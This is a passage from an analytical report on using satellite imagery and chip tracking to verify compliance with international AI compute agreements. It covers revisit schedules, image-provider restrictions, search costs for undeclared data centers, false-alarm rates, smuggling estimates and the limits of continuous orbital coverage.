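In a slow case, the builder needs 600 days from the first visible sign to running chips, close to the 612 days at Horinger's first building. Delivery and analysis take 14 days and the response takes 180. That leaves 406 days for nine intervals, so T can be about 45 days.

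In a fast case, the window is 120 days, close to the time xAI claimed for Colossus 1. Delivery and analysis take 7 days and the response takes 90. That leaves 23 days, so T falls to about 2.6 days. The window is a fifth as long as in the slow case, but the monitor has to look nearly 18 times as often.

No interval is short enough if A + R is at least as long as W, as in the first section's example. This would have been true at Colossus 2 if an analyst had waited for the chillers to appear before raising the alarm. The chips were running at most 41 days after an image showed the chillers, so a 90-day response would have been too slow to stop them.

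The table shows the longest interval after one change to each example.

| Change | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 days | 2.6 days |
| W 10% shorter | 38 days | 1.2 days |
| R 10% shorter | 47 days | 3.6 days |
| A halved | 46 days | 2.9 days |
| p = 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 81 days | 4.6 days |
| p = 0.2 instead of 0.3 | 29 days | 1.6 days |

In the slow case, p matters most, because W is so much longer than A + R that errors of a few weeks make little difference. In the fast case, W and R matter at least as much as p, because the interval depends on the small difference between them. Estimates of W can easily be wrong by 12 days, and if the builder finishes that much sooner than expected, the longest interval shrinks by more than half.

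If the builder is fast, a government may therefore gain more by preparing its response in advance than by buying extra images. Cutting R from 90 to 60 days in the fast case would raise the longest interval from 2.6 to 5.9 days.

### Delays after the image is taken

Delivery can now take only minutes. According to 24 Канал, Vantor delivered images in 11 minutes in tests of a new system, and a separate system gets images to Ukrainian soldiers in about 15 minutes, down from hours or days. Vantor achieved this speed mostly by processing data near the ground stations that receive it. The company also claims a seven-minute delivery to Ukrainian forces, but this has not been independently confirmed. Planet's images are often available within hours, according to Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026).

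Most of A is therefore the time until an analyst studies the image and reports the result. Epoch AI updated its Horinger page on November 6, 2026, when the latest image listed there was 78 days old. Epoch AI may have studied that image much earlier, but a reader who relied only on the page would have had no newer view of the site. Glaser and Niemeyer suggest using software to flag changes at nuclear sites for analysts to check. Such software would be especially useful for a monitor that ordered images of many data centers every few days, since most images would show nothing new.

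A provider can also withhold images. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, Planet delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. A week later it extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran and nearby allied bases, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet said at the time that no government had ordered this. In early April it began withholding images indefinitely, retroactive to March 9. Dawn's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* reports that the company was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers.

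Vantor has also limited who may order new images of parts of the region or buy old ones, though it describes this as its own policy. The limit on old images would affect analysts who had missed a short stage of construction. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy nonprofit, objected to Planet's decision in Space.com's article *'It probably will start a precedent'*. According to the article, the decision appeared to be the first time anyone had restricted satellite images of such a large region.

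Planet later restored access to images of nearly 800 sites in Iran but kept the limits for most of the Middle East, according to a July summary of BBC reporting (LB.ua, *BBC*, 2026). In November, Abdel-Ghani relayed a New York Times report that the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, including places where US forces are not officially stationed (*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, 2026). Euronews was still reporting restrictions on November 30 (*Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*, 2026).

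Stargate UAE and the Ajman data center are both in a Gulf state. Outsiders who relied on Planet to follow them could have lost current images midway through construction, for reasons unrelated to AI.

Free satellite images can also be delayed. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat compared the capture and release times of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images and found an extra delay of about 24 hours for Gaza, Israel and some nearby areas since March 28. The European Commission confirmed that it restricts some images but did not say where. These images normally appear within hours, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*. In July, the EU had also announced a delay for the Gulf of Oman at the request of the United States, but it withdrew the decision two weeks later and declared it void.

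A delay can matter much more for a fast site than for a slow one. Adding 14 days to A reduces the longest interval from 45 to 44 days in the slow case, but from 2.6 days to 1 day in the fast case. A 24-hour delay matters little in either case. If the provider withholds images indefinitely, more frequent passes do not help, and a second provider may not help either if the same government can ask both to withhold images. A treaty organization would need its own satellites or access to satellites from several countries.

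### Ordering again after a failed look

The formula for T assumes that the monitor keeps to a fixed timetable even when a cloud ruins the image. In the slow case, the monitor would wait another 45 days after each failure. Satellite operators can instead try again on the next suitable pass, and some orders stay open until an image is clear enough.

If the monitor waits T days after each usable look but only r days after each failed one, the first attempt to show a new sign comes at most T days after the sign appears. The other n − 1 attempts follow at intervals of r. The condition becomes

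T = W − A − R − (n − 1) × r

With daily retries in the fast case, T is 120 − 7 − 90 − 8, or 15 days instead of 2.6. The monitor would average about one attempt every five days, roughly half as many as on the fixed timetable. If cloud persists as in the earlier illustration, n is 18 and T falls to 6 days, still more than twice the 2.6-day fixed interval that independent attempts would allow.

Fast delivery is most useful when an image fails, because the monitor must learn of the failure quickly to order the next image promptly. Saving a few hours on the final report matters much less when the response takes months.

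In the slow case, this formula allows an interval of more than a year, even with daily retries. That is too long to wait, because the builder might be faster than expected. Looking every month would also show whether work was progressing at all. Cleanview, a company that sells data on data center projects, found from images taken a month apart that the Matador project's site in Texas was making no progress. The project's developer, Fermi America, had claimed on its website that the first stage of construction was complete.

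### The gaps in the Horinger record

The estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site more than doubled, from 19,000 to 41,000 H100e, in the 68 days between two consecutive images of one building. The first image, from March 5, 2026, showed water vapor above some of Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet operational at full capacity. In the next image of Building 4, from May 12, Epoch AI saw colored smudges on its fans and cars parked outside, and judged that it had reached full capacity.

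Outsiders cannot tell from this record when Building 4 started running. If it started immediately after the March image, its 22,000 H100e could have performed about 5 × 10^25 operations by May 12 at 40% utilization, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. If it started halfway between then and May 12, they could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25. Some of the chips may also have been running before March 5, since Epoch AI ruled out only operation at full capacity.

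Some gaps in the record are longer. Epoch AI's next entry for this part of the site is from August 18, 98 days later, when it judged that Building 5 was also operational. Capacity had risen again, from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e. Building 5 still needed some work in May, so it probably did not start operating right after the May image.

The longest gap in sharp images of the whole site was 267 days, from June 11, 2025, to March 5, 2026. Epoch AI's capacity estimate was the same before and after the gap, but an analyst could not have known that during it. If Building 4, which already looked mostly finished in June 2025, had run with all of its later chips throughout the gap, it could have performed about 2 × 10^26 operations. That is an upper limit on what a monitor could have missed there by not looking, and an unlikely one because some of the building's cooling towers were missing when the gap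 began.

These gaps are in a public database, and satellites passed over the site much more often. Sentinel-2 had at least 13 opportunities to photograph the site during the 68 days, although none of its images could have shown a turning fan. Epoch AI's page lists only seven sharp images between February 2025 and August 2026, roughly one every three months. That frequency is reasonable for researchers estimating capacity, but it would be a poor choice for a government that needed to know when the chips started running.

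If p were 0.3, attempts every 5 days would give a usable look within 45 days of the start, with 95% confidence. But moving fans do not leave smudges in every clear image, and if smudges appeared in only half, p would be 0.15, n would be 19, and the bound would be 95 days, longer than the gap in the record. Daily attempts would reduce the bound to 19 days, or somewhat more if cloud persisted. Someone who needs to date the start of operation closely therefore has to look almost daily once the hall is finished, or add other evidence such as heat.

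### A schedule that follows construction

A monitor can look rarely at first and more often as the site approaches operation. The schedule below assumes p = 0.3 and independent attempts. In the last two rows, the government has already prepared its response and needs only 14 days to carry it out, as in a short-notice inspection under an existing treaty.

| Stage | Images | Next attempt after a usable look | Next attempt after a failed one | Usable look of a new sign, with 95% confidence |
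|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared ground | Free 10 m images or radar, sometimes a sharp image | 30 days | 5 days | Within 70 days |
| Foundations and frame | 50 cm optical, with radar in cloudy seasons | 14 days | 5 days | Within 54 days |
| Roof on, cooling and power equipment arriving | 30 cm optical | 7 days | 2 days | Within 23 days |
| Finished, start expected | 30 cm optical and thermal | 3 days | 1 day | Within 11 days |

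For cleared ground, the 70 days plus 7 for analysis and 90 for the response total 167 days. That is well within the 233 days, at most, that Colossus 2 took, but too long for a builder who finishes in 120 days. If the owner has built that fast before, or the first two images show unusual progress, the monitor should start taking an image every 15 days, with daily retries.

The interval in the second row is short enough for a satellite to see a floor that stays exposed for two months. In the third row, 23 days plus 2 for analysis and 14 for the response add up to 39 days. That is just within the 41 days between the image of the chillers at Colossus 2 and its first running cluster.

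In the last row, the aim is to act before a running cluster reaches a forbidden amount of computation. With 1 day for analysis and 14 for the response, the total is 26 days, slightly less than the 29 days that 100,000 H100s need for 10^26 operations. The margin disappears if cloud persists or the fans and heat are hard to recognize. A much larger cluster would reach the limit sooner, so satellite images alone are not enough for it. An operator who timed the chips to run between passes would also be harder to catch.

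Camera time is unlikely to limit this schedule. A hundred sites in the last row would need about 63 attempts a day. If each image covered 100 square kilometers, the total would be less than a thousandth of the area Vantor photographs daily. The monitor's main costs would be priority orders and analysts' time.

A large campus can be in several rows at once. At Horinger in August 2026, Building 6 was still under construction, while Building 2 was nearly ready and Epoch AI expected it to start running in December. Building 2 would soon need images every three days, but Building 6 would need them only every two weeks. The buildings are in different zones of the site, so if one image did not cover both, the monitor could order images of each on a separate schedule.

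## How to search for undeclared sites

Someone looking for an undeclared site may know only which country to search. They have to cover a vast area where most large new buildings are warehouses, factories or housing, so they may photograph the right building in time without recognizing it.

### What a full sweep would cost

According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial satellite images cost between roughly $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so imaging the whole country once at high resolution would cost about $144 million at the lowest price. At that price, monthly imaging would cost $1.7 billion a year, and weekly imaging $7.5 billion.

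*Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT*, which describes a small trial of public-source research in 2025, gives a lower price of $8 per square kilometer, with a minimum order of 25 square kilometers. One pass over China would still cost $77 million. A government buying in bulk could probably negotiate a better price, but it would also need people to study the images. If an analyst spent 10 seconds on each square kilometer, reviewing one pass would take about 27,000 hours, or a year's work for 15 people.

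Nearly all of the search would cover places without data centers. The 100 MW site in Ajman has a planned footprint of 100,000 square meters, which is about 1,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. At the same resolution, China takes up 96 billion pixels.

People have nevertheless found important sites by searching large areas. In 2021, Decker Eveleth, then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, China, by examining commercial satellite images. A month later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen reported a second silo field near Hami, where construction had begun less than five months earlier, in March. But the silos stood in a regular grid on nearly empty land, and many had the same distinctive dome covers. Data centers vary much more and often stand among other industrial buildings.

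### Narrowing the search in stages

A cheaper method is tip and cue, in which the searcher uses a coarse or inexpensive source to decide where to point a sharper sensor. For data centers, this could start with software that compares free Sentinel-2 images from different dates and marks patches of ground that have changed and stayed changed. One useful measure is the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI), which relies on the fact that plants absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light:

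NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

The index is typically above 0.6 for dense vegetation and between about 0.1 and 0.2 for bare soil, so it drops sharply when a builder clears a green field.

Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* applied this measure to known sites and controlled for the season, so that winter vegetation loss would not be mistaken for construction. Nineteen sites showed a detectable construction break between 2020 and 2025. Fourteen showed a drop in the index of at least 0.15, with a median of 0.35, and the loss stayed within the site's footprint. This suggests that free images can reveal the clearing for many large data centers. But because the study looked only at known sites, it does not measure how many farms, quarries and warehouses would produce the same signal. The measure also works poorly in deserts, which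 have little vegetation to lose. There, the software would have to look for changes in brightness or in radar echoes.

The next step is to filter the changed patches by land use and access to power. A searcher can prioritize large industrial plots near a high-voltage line or substation over new fields and housing estates. But maps of the power grid may be incomplete. Ren, Hu and colleagues note in a review that information about energy systems is often limited, expensive or available only under a nondisclosure agreement. They describe how machine learning can extract such information from satellite and aerial images, which are too numerous for people to analyze by hand.

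The filter can also discard a real data center. Colossus 2 started with gas turbines across the state border, so a search that required a nearby substation might have missed it at first. Epoch AI expects almost every data center to connect to the grid eventually, but the connection may come after the chips start running. Using power lines to rank candidates is therefore safer than discarding those without them.

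The searcher then orders sharp images of the remaining candidates and looks for signs that distinguish a data center from a warehouse. At $15 per square kilometer and a minimum order of 25 square kilometers, each image would cost $375. Thermal images can also help at this stage, but they are impractical for the initial sweep because covering China would take about 600,000 of SatVu's images.

Finally, the searcher checks other records, such as building permits, company registrations, electricity contracts and equipment orders. In the United States, data centers normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the application may include the owner's name and a site plan. Many countries publish much less, and a secret government project may have no public permit.

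The table shows how these stages could narrow a search of China over one year. All the numbers except the area and the price of an image are assumptions.

| Stage | Places left afterward | Chance that a real site passes the stage | Cost of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change detection in free images | 20,000 patches | 90% | None |
| Filtering by land use and power | 2,000 candidates | 90% | None |
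| One sharp image of each candidate | 100 buildings | 90% | $750,000 |
| Other records | 20 buildings | 90% | None |

The images would cost about 0.5% as much as imaging the whole country once at high resolution. But each stage would discard one real site in ten, so a real site would have only a 66% chance of passing all four (0.9^4). The searcher could test the stages on known data centers and loosen the one that discards the most of them.

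A searcher may also photograph a site too early to identify it. At Colossus 2, a sharp image taken soon after the clearing would have shown only a construction site. The satellite image that showed the chillers came 192 days after clearing began, and the first cluster was running at most 41 days after that image. The searcher therefore has to keep a list of promising candidates and photograph them again, as if they were known sites.

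### Madison County

A single clue can make a site much easier to find. When Epoch AI found an Amazon data center in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts started with a New York Times report about Amazon's data centers in the state and eventually had to search only one county.

Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometers, roughly one five-thousandth of the United States. A sharp image of the whole county would cost less than $30,000 at the Federation's lowest price. The analysts also knew who owned the site and what the owner's other buildings looked like. Without the news report, they would have had to pick out one patch of cleared land from thousands across the country.

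Other discoveries also began with clues from outside the images. Epoch AI learned about the Goodnight data center in Texas from the data company Aterio. It found Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany by accident while searching images for part of Meta's Prometheus, but the area was already known for data centers.

The 2025 trial used a similar approach at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted photographs and named the town. The tester bought a $200 satellite image, received it 90 minutes later, and matched its ground texture and a cross-shaped feature to a video of the site. Google Earth's free images were of little use because the latest one was from 2023. *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT* concludes that satellite images seem more useful for confirming clues than for finding data centers without any. The notes acknowledge that this was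 a single easy case, but Epoch AI's experience supports the same conclusion.

### How false alarms accumulate

A search that looks often gives software more chances to mistake an innocent building for a data center. If the software makes this mistake with probability e on each look, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in m looks is

1 − (1 − e)^m

If each look has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a building, weekly looks have a 1 − 0.99^52, or 41%, chance of wrongly flagging it at least once in a year. With monthly looks, the chance is 11%. If the country has 10,000 large new buildings, the weekly search would wrongly flag about 4,070 of them in the first year.

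The searcher can reduce false alarms by requiring several positive looks in a row before reporting a building. The table assumes that every weekly look is usable and that the software always recognizes a real data center once the sign is visible.

| Rule for a report | Innocent buildings reported in a year | False reports among 10,000 buildings | Longest wait for a real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive look | 41% | About 4,070 | 7 days |
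| Two in a row | 0.5% | About 50 | 14 days |
| Three in a row | 0.005% | Less than 1 | 21 days |

A second look thus removes almost 99% of the false reports and adds only a week. The delay is longer in cloudy places. If only 30% of weekly attempts are usable, the searcher needs 9 attempts (63 days) to be 95% sure of one usable look, 14 (98 days) for two and 19 (133 days) for three. Each innocent building would get only about 16 usable looks a year, so the single-look rule would wrongly report about 15% of innocent buildings each year.

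The searcher can avoid much of this delay by ordering the second image as soon as the first is positive. Daily attempts, each with the same 30% success rate, would give a 95% chance of getting that second image within nine days. It makes sense to save these priority orders for buildings that have already triggered an alarm.

Even with a low false alarm rate, most reports can be mistaken when real sites are rare. Suppose 10 undeclared data centers are among the 10,000 innocent buildings. Under the single-look rule, only about 1 in 400 reported buildings is a real data center. Requiring two positive looks raises the share to about 17%, and requiring three raises it to about 95%. Under the inequality for acting on a report, a 17% chance may justify asking a government about a building, but not attacking it.

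The 95% figure is too high because the software's errors are rarely independent from one look to the next. A refrigerated warehouse with rows of cooling units on its roof looks much the same every week, so software that mistakes it for a data center once will probably do so again. If the software misidentifies the same 50 of the 10,000 buildings every time, the share of correct reports would stay near 17% even with three looks.

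A different kind of evidence, such as an equipment order, would help more. If the odds that a building is a data center are 1 to 5 (17%), finding an order that is ten times as likely for a data center as for another building raises them to 2 to 1 (67%). An order for large transformers might be weaker evidence, since factories need them too, while an order for server racks might be much stronger.

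### How well can software recognize data centers?

The Federation of American Scientists calls automated data center detection "primarily conceptual at present". It would require many training images and a model that can accurately distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI's 99 sites would be a small training set, especially as most are in the United States and designs differ between companies and countries.

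Published accuracy figures are scarce. The classifier behind Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit missed all four data centers below that size, but a classifier that recognizes half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The perfect record on larger sites is encouraging, but a searcher would also need to know how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centers. One false alarm per 1,000 square kilometers would produce 9,600 false alarms in a single pass over China.

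Companies already sell software for an easier version of the task. Vantor (2026) offers object detection models that help customers see whether a data center project is active or stalled, whether major equipment is present, and whether the buildings are growing. The customer already knows where the project is and roughly what should appear there. Software that does this well could still produce thousands of false alarms when searching a whole country.

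The closest example of a successful worldwide search is probably *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), a map of commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines. The project trained its models on locations from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit, ran them on sharp images from the second quarter of 2024, and used a second, simpler model to remove false positives. The dataset also gives construction dates going back to October 2017. The project shows that software can search the world's land for a particular kind of structure if someone pays for the images and computing.

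Even so, *Global Renewables Watch* notes that such models need large, representative sets of labeled examples and considerable labor to filter out false positives. Data centers also vary much more in appearance from place to place than solar panels or wind turbines do, and their most distinctive part is indoors, unlike a solar farm's panels.

A convincing test of software that detects data centers would use regions it was not trained on. Independent researchers would list the data centers there from permits and other records, then compare the list with the software's results. They would need to report the share of real sites found and the number of false alarms per 1,000 square kilometers, separately for each size of site. Both figures are needed to judge the software because a developer can find more sites by accepting more false alarms.

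### What Epoch AI's 46% measures

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%). In November 2025, the estimate was 15%, according to 404 Media. These estimates help show how complete public knowledge is, but they do not measure the share of sites that satellites detect.

Epoch AI calculates its database's coverage by comparing the capacity of the listed sites with the total capacity it estimates from chip sales. Coverage therefore rises when Epoch AI adds a site that a company has announced, even though no one discovered the site by satellite.

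The percentage is also a share of capacity, so large sites dominate it. Suppose the world had ten sites of 1 gigawatt each and a thousand sites of 10 MW each, all with the same kind of chips. A database that listed only the ten large sites would cover 50% of the capacity but only about 1% of the sites. For an agreement with a low limit on computing capacity, the share of sites would matter more.

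The database also leaves out some sites because of Epoch AI's priorities. Epoch AI mostly adds the largest sites first, accepts smaller ones outside the United States for geographic balance, and generally excludes data centers that started operating before 2024. Some of the missing 54% may therefore be in sites that anyone could find. The number of sites rose from 75 on August 4, 2026, to 99 later in the year, but this doesn't mean that satellites got better at detecting them.

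The 46% coverage figure is also weak evidence about secret sites, because most of the builders in the database worked openly. Coverage of sites that a state built in breach of a treaty could be far lower.

To measure what satellites contribute, a research group could search for sites using only images while another used only records. If the second group listed 80 sites and the first independently found 48 of them, the image search would have detected 60% of the listed sites. If the first group found 60 sites in all, the total number could be estimated as

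60 × 80 / 48 = 100

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two samples. It assumes that being on one list does not affect a site's chance of being on the other. That assumption is doubtful here, because large sites are easier for either search to find and both searches may miss a well-hidden one. The true total would then be higher than the estimate.

### Where more frequent images do not help

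More frequent images help only if a site has some sign that the sensor can detect. If a building looks like any other office or factory, daily images would cost more than monthly ones without revealing more.

The main problem with small data centers is distinguishing them from other buildings. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they can fit into existing commercial or industrial buildings, without the outdoor equipment of a large campus. Lowering the size threshold also adds candidates, because there are many more small industrial buildings than large ones. Better sensors and records could help, but taking images more often would mainly produce more images of the wrong buildings.

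When a project uses several sites, finding one of them may not reveal the project's full size. An analyst could correctly measure each site's power and still need financial records or network data to learn that the sites belong to the same project. Underground sites may show signs of excavation but have little visible equipment afterward. In shared buildings, the analyst may see plenty of cooling equipment but not be able to tell how much of it serves AI chips, or whose chips they are.

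A declared data center may also contain chips that are missing from its declaration. Baker considers this case separately from secret data centers because the remedies differ. For areas that should contain no AI chips, he suggests video cameras and inspections for undeclared items. Inspectors could look for hidden rooms by comparing the building with its plans, a practice the International Atomic Energy Agency calls design information verification. Repeated satellite images would add almost nothing because a satellite would already have found the building.

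To find undeclared sites, Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspicious places and information from suppliers. Data centers need many specialized components besides AI chips, and a manufacturer's delivery records for these could lead analysts to a town or a building, much as the New York Times report led Epoch AI to Madison County. Images could then show whether anything there matched the delivery.

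### Why track the chips?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, gives three reasons for tracking AI chips instead of searching for data centers. The first is that a state could split a training run across small sites, as in the earlier example of 20 sites. Scher and Thiergart expect this problem to grow as chips become more efficient, and they estimate that computing per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A site with 100,000 H100e needs about 85 MW at Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing. If that rate of improvement continued, the same capacity would need less than 10 MW in under five years, which is below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

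They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. They cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity, most of which would not contain AI chips. Some may run classified government networks, so states might resist inspections that had nothing to do with AI. Even a perfect data center detector would therefore give inspectors a long list of mostly irrelevant buildings, some of them possibly politically sensitive.

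The third argument is that fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that AI needs, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors could record chips there and follow them through sale, installation and resale. They would start from these factories instead of searching 9.6 million square kilometers of land, and tracking does not depend on whether the chips' final location is visible from above.

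Chip tracking can also fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, so the evidence for large-scale smuggling does not come only from this estimate.

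Records can show how some of those chips travel. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had been diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

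At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would have contained roughly 440 chips. The two groups together total around 500 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. This comparison is very rough, because the chips were of different types and the periods only partly overlap, but it suggests that public records are more useful for identifying routes and buyers than for measuring the total flow.

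These failures happened under export controls, which many sellers and buyers had reasons to evade and which China had not agreed to enforce. A treaty that gave inspectors access to chip factories and required owners to account for every chip could do better. Inspectors would still have trouble tracing chips that went missing before the treaty took effect.

Satellites could help find some of those chips. At about one kilowatt per H100e, 660,000 H100e would use around 660 MW. Some may be running in data centers that are already known, but any large group in an undeclared site would need visible cooling and power equipment. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction. They think that focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less able than states to hide their activities.

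### How large could a covert project be?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) considers what might escape such monitoring. In its scenario, which the group recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A supplement estimates how much computing power China could secretly divert before the agreement took effect.

The supplement's 80% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of the deal. The supplement assumes that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal starts and does so competently. It also assumes that the United States carries out the scenario's monitoring policies competently but obtains no unambiguous evidence of a violation. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

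The scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the total. The project's members expect it to progress slowly because computing power drives much of AI research, and about half of the world's much larger declared capacity would also be doing AI research. Its progress would stay slow only if new algorithms were kept from it, since a better algorithm would let it do more with the same chips. In the scenario, the declared projects therefore progress more through additional computing power than through new algorithms.

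China could divert more chips if it started several years before the deal, when monitoring was weaker. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 already equals 0.33% of the scenario's total for 2029. Not all of those chips would still be useful or easy to hide by then, but some could be, so a treaty would need an inventory of old chips as well as controls on new ones.

Whether satellites can detect a project depends more on the size of each site than on the project's total size. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, 500,000 H100e would need about 425 MW. Two more years of efficiency gains at 1.6 times a year would reduce that to about 170 MW. Satellites could still detect a single site of that size, although an analyst would have to distinguish it from ordinary data centers of similar size. If the chips were spread across many small sites, some or all of those sites could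 be below the 10 MW limit.

Members of the AI Futures Project think that a covert project of this size would very likely be detected eventually, even if it were not caught while diverting chips, though they are less sure of that without new technology. They expect that by 2040, lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing its contents will make them very confident that no covert project exists. They say that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains, so the estimates are best read as informed judgments, not as measurements of how well any detection system works.

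## Whether to watch continuously or periodically

All the schedules so far leave gaps of hours, days or weeks between looks. A government worried about missing something in those gaps could try to close them with aircraft, ground cameras, or satellites that always have the site in view. This would cost far more than periodic images and show almost nothing new for most of the construction period. Continuous coverage is more useful for events that last hours or days, and against an operator who knows when the next look is due.

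### What a fixed view from space requires

A geostationary satellite, one that appears to stay still above the equator, takes coarse images because light waves spread slightly when they enter a telescope. This effect, called diffraction, blurs details smaller than about

smallest detail = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / mirror width

A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 km up. To separate details 1 m apart in green light, which has a wavelength of about 500 nanometers, it needs a mirror about 22 m wide (1.22 × (5 × 10^−7) × (3.58 × 10^7) / 1). For 30 cm details, the mirror would have to be 73 m wide. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, and its mirror, which is 6.5 m wide, had to unfold in space.

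These widths apply to a site on the equator directly below the satellite. Horinger is about 40 degrees north, so the satellite would see it at a slant, and 1 m details would become about 1.5 m in the north-south direction. Imaging heat is harder still because infrared waves are longer. At a wavelength of 4 micrometers, matching HotSat-2's 3.5 m resolution would take a mirror about 50 m wide.

DARPA (2013), the Pentagon's research agency, warned that glass mirrors would soon be too large, heavy and costly for any rocket, and experimented instead with thin membranes etched with a pattern that focuses light. The design in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's MOIRE* had a 20 m membrane that would film an area of more than 10 by 10 km at no less than one frame a second and show details smaller than 2.5 m. By the formula above, a membrane that wide could in principle separate details of 1.1 m, so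 the target was cautious. DARPA's *MOIRE* describes a ground-based experiment, for which the agency planned to build only a section of a 5 m prototype. The program has ended, and no public record shows a membrane telescope of that size in orbit.

China has gone furthest in developing geostationary cameras. According to *No Place to Hide*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the country's Gaofen-4 satellite has a resolution of 50 m and can take three images a minute. Experts believe that two later satellites reach about 15 m. A fourth, Yaogan-41, launched in December 2023, might approach 2.5 m if its builders managed to use technology that Chinese researchers had expected to perfect by 2020. That estimate is probably too generous, because a resolution of 2.5 m would require a mirror almost 9 m wide, wider than the James Webb telescope's. China also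 had the only geostationary radar satellite, with a resolution of 20 m.

Such satellites add little to Sentinel-2's free 10 m imagery for finding a data center. Their main advantage is that they can photograph a site when a gap opens in the clouds, which would help with spotting cleared land and large roofs in a rainy season. They could not show whether a chiller was running.

### How many low satellites it would take

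Suppose a satellite 500 km up can tilt its camera far enough to see 500 km in any direction. The circle within its reach moves across the ground at about 7 km per second, so a site stays inside it for at most about 140 seconds. Some satellites film during that time. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, describes videos of up to 90 seconds and notes that they can show vapor rising from a cooling tower or vehicles moving, which a single image cannot.

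Each satellite covers a circle of about 785,000 square kilometers. The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometers, so covering all of it at all times would take about 650 satellites if the circles did not overlap. Circles must overlap to leave no gaps, which adds at least 21% and brings the total to around 785. Real orbits would require more, because satellites crowd together away from the equator. If each of the 785 satellites cost $10 million to build and launch and lasted five years, the fleet would cost about $1.6 billion a year. Monitoring only a hundred sites would save little, because the satellites that pass over them spend most of their time over oceans and other countries.

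A satellite within reach of a site may still not photograph it. A sharp camera covers a strip perhaps 13 km wide, so operators of a satellite passing over northern Virginia would have to choose among many data centers. Watching around the clock would also require radar or thermal sensors for the night.

### How close existing fleets come

The OECD's *Expanding access to satellite earth observation data* (2026) cites a US Geological Survey count of 472 Earth observation satellites in 2024, 202 operated by governments and 270 by private companies. That is fewer than the 650 needed for continuous coverage before allowing for overlap, and the satellites have many owners, orbits and purposes.

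Governments have since added many more satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has launched more than 200 in the past few years, according to NRO (2026). Many belong to a new constellation of many smaller satellites, which made more than 400,000 "collections" in 2025. The office claims shorter revisit times and greater persistence but does not say how often it can revisit a site. If a collection is roughly one image, the constellation took about 1,100 images a day worldwide. Imaging 100 data centers every hour would take 2,400 a day, more than twice as many.

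China's fleet is similar in size. CSIS counts around 300 Chinese surveillance satellites in lower orbits, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) links China's satellite launches to a dramatic increase in its capacity for persistent surveillance. In *China's satellites are improving rapidly. The PLA will benefit*, Juliana Suess of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, puts the gaps between Chinese low-orbit images of any one spot at under 30 minutes.

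Suess's figure is plausible for passes. At the equator, a satellite in a near-polar orbit with the reach assumed above passes a given site about three times every four days. Three hundred satellites would make around 230 passes a day, or one every six minutes if the passes were evenly spread. But some of the 300 cannot tilt far enough to have that reach, many passes come at night, and no fleet photographs every spot on every pass.

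Commercial fleets are smaller. The Chinese company Chang Guang runs about 130 Jilin-1 satellites, which can revisit a place several times a day, according to China in Space's *Chinese commercial imaging spacecraft pull ahead of U.S. counterparts*. Plans for larger fleets are often delayed. In 2015, Pabian reported that BlackSky intended to have 60 satellites in orbit by 2019, but it had only four by the end of that year. A monitor should therefore be careful about relying on fleets that have been announced but not launched.

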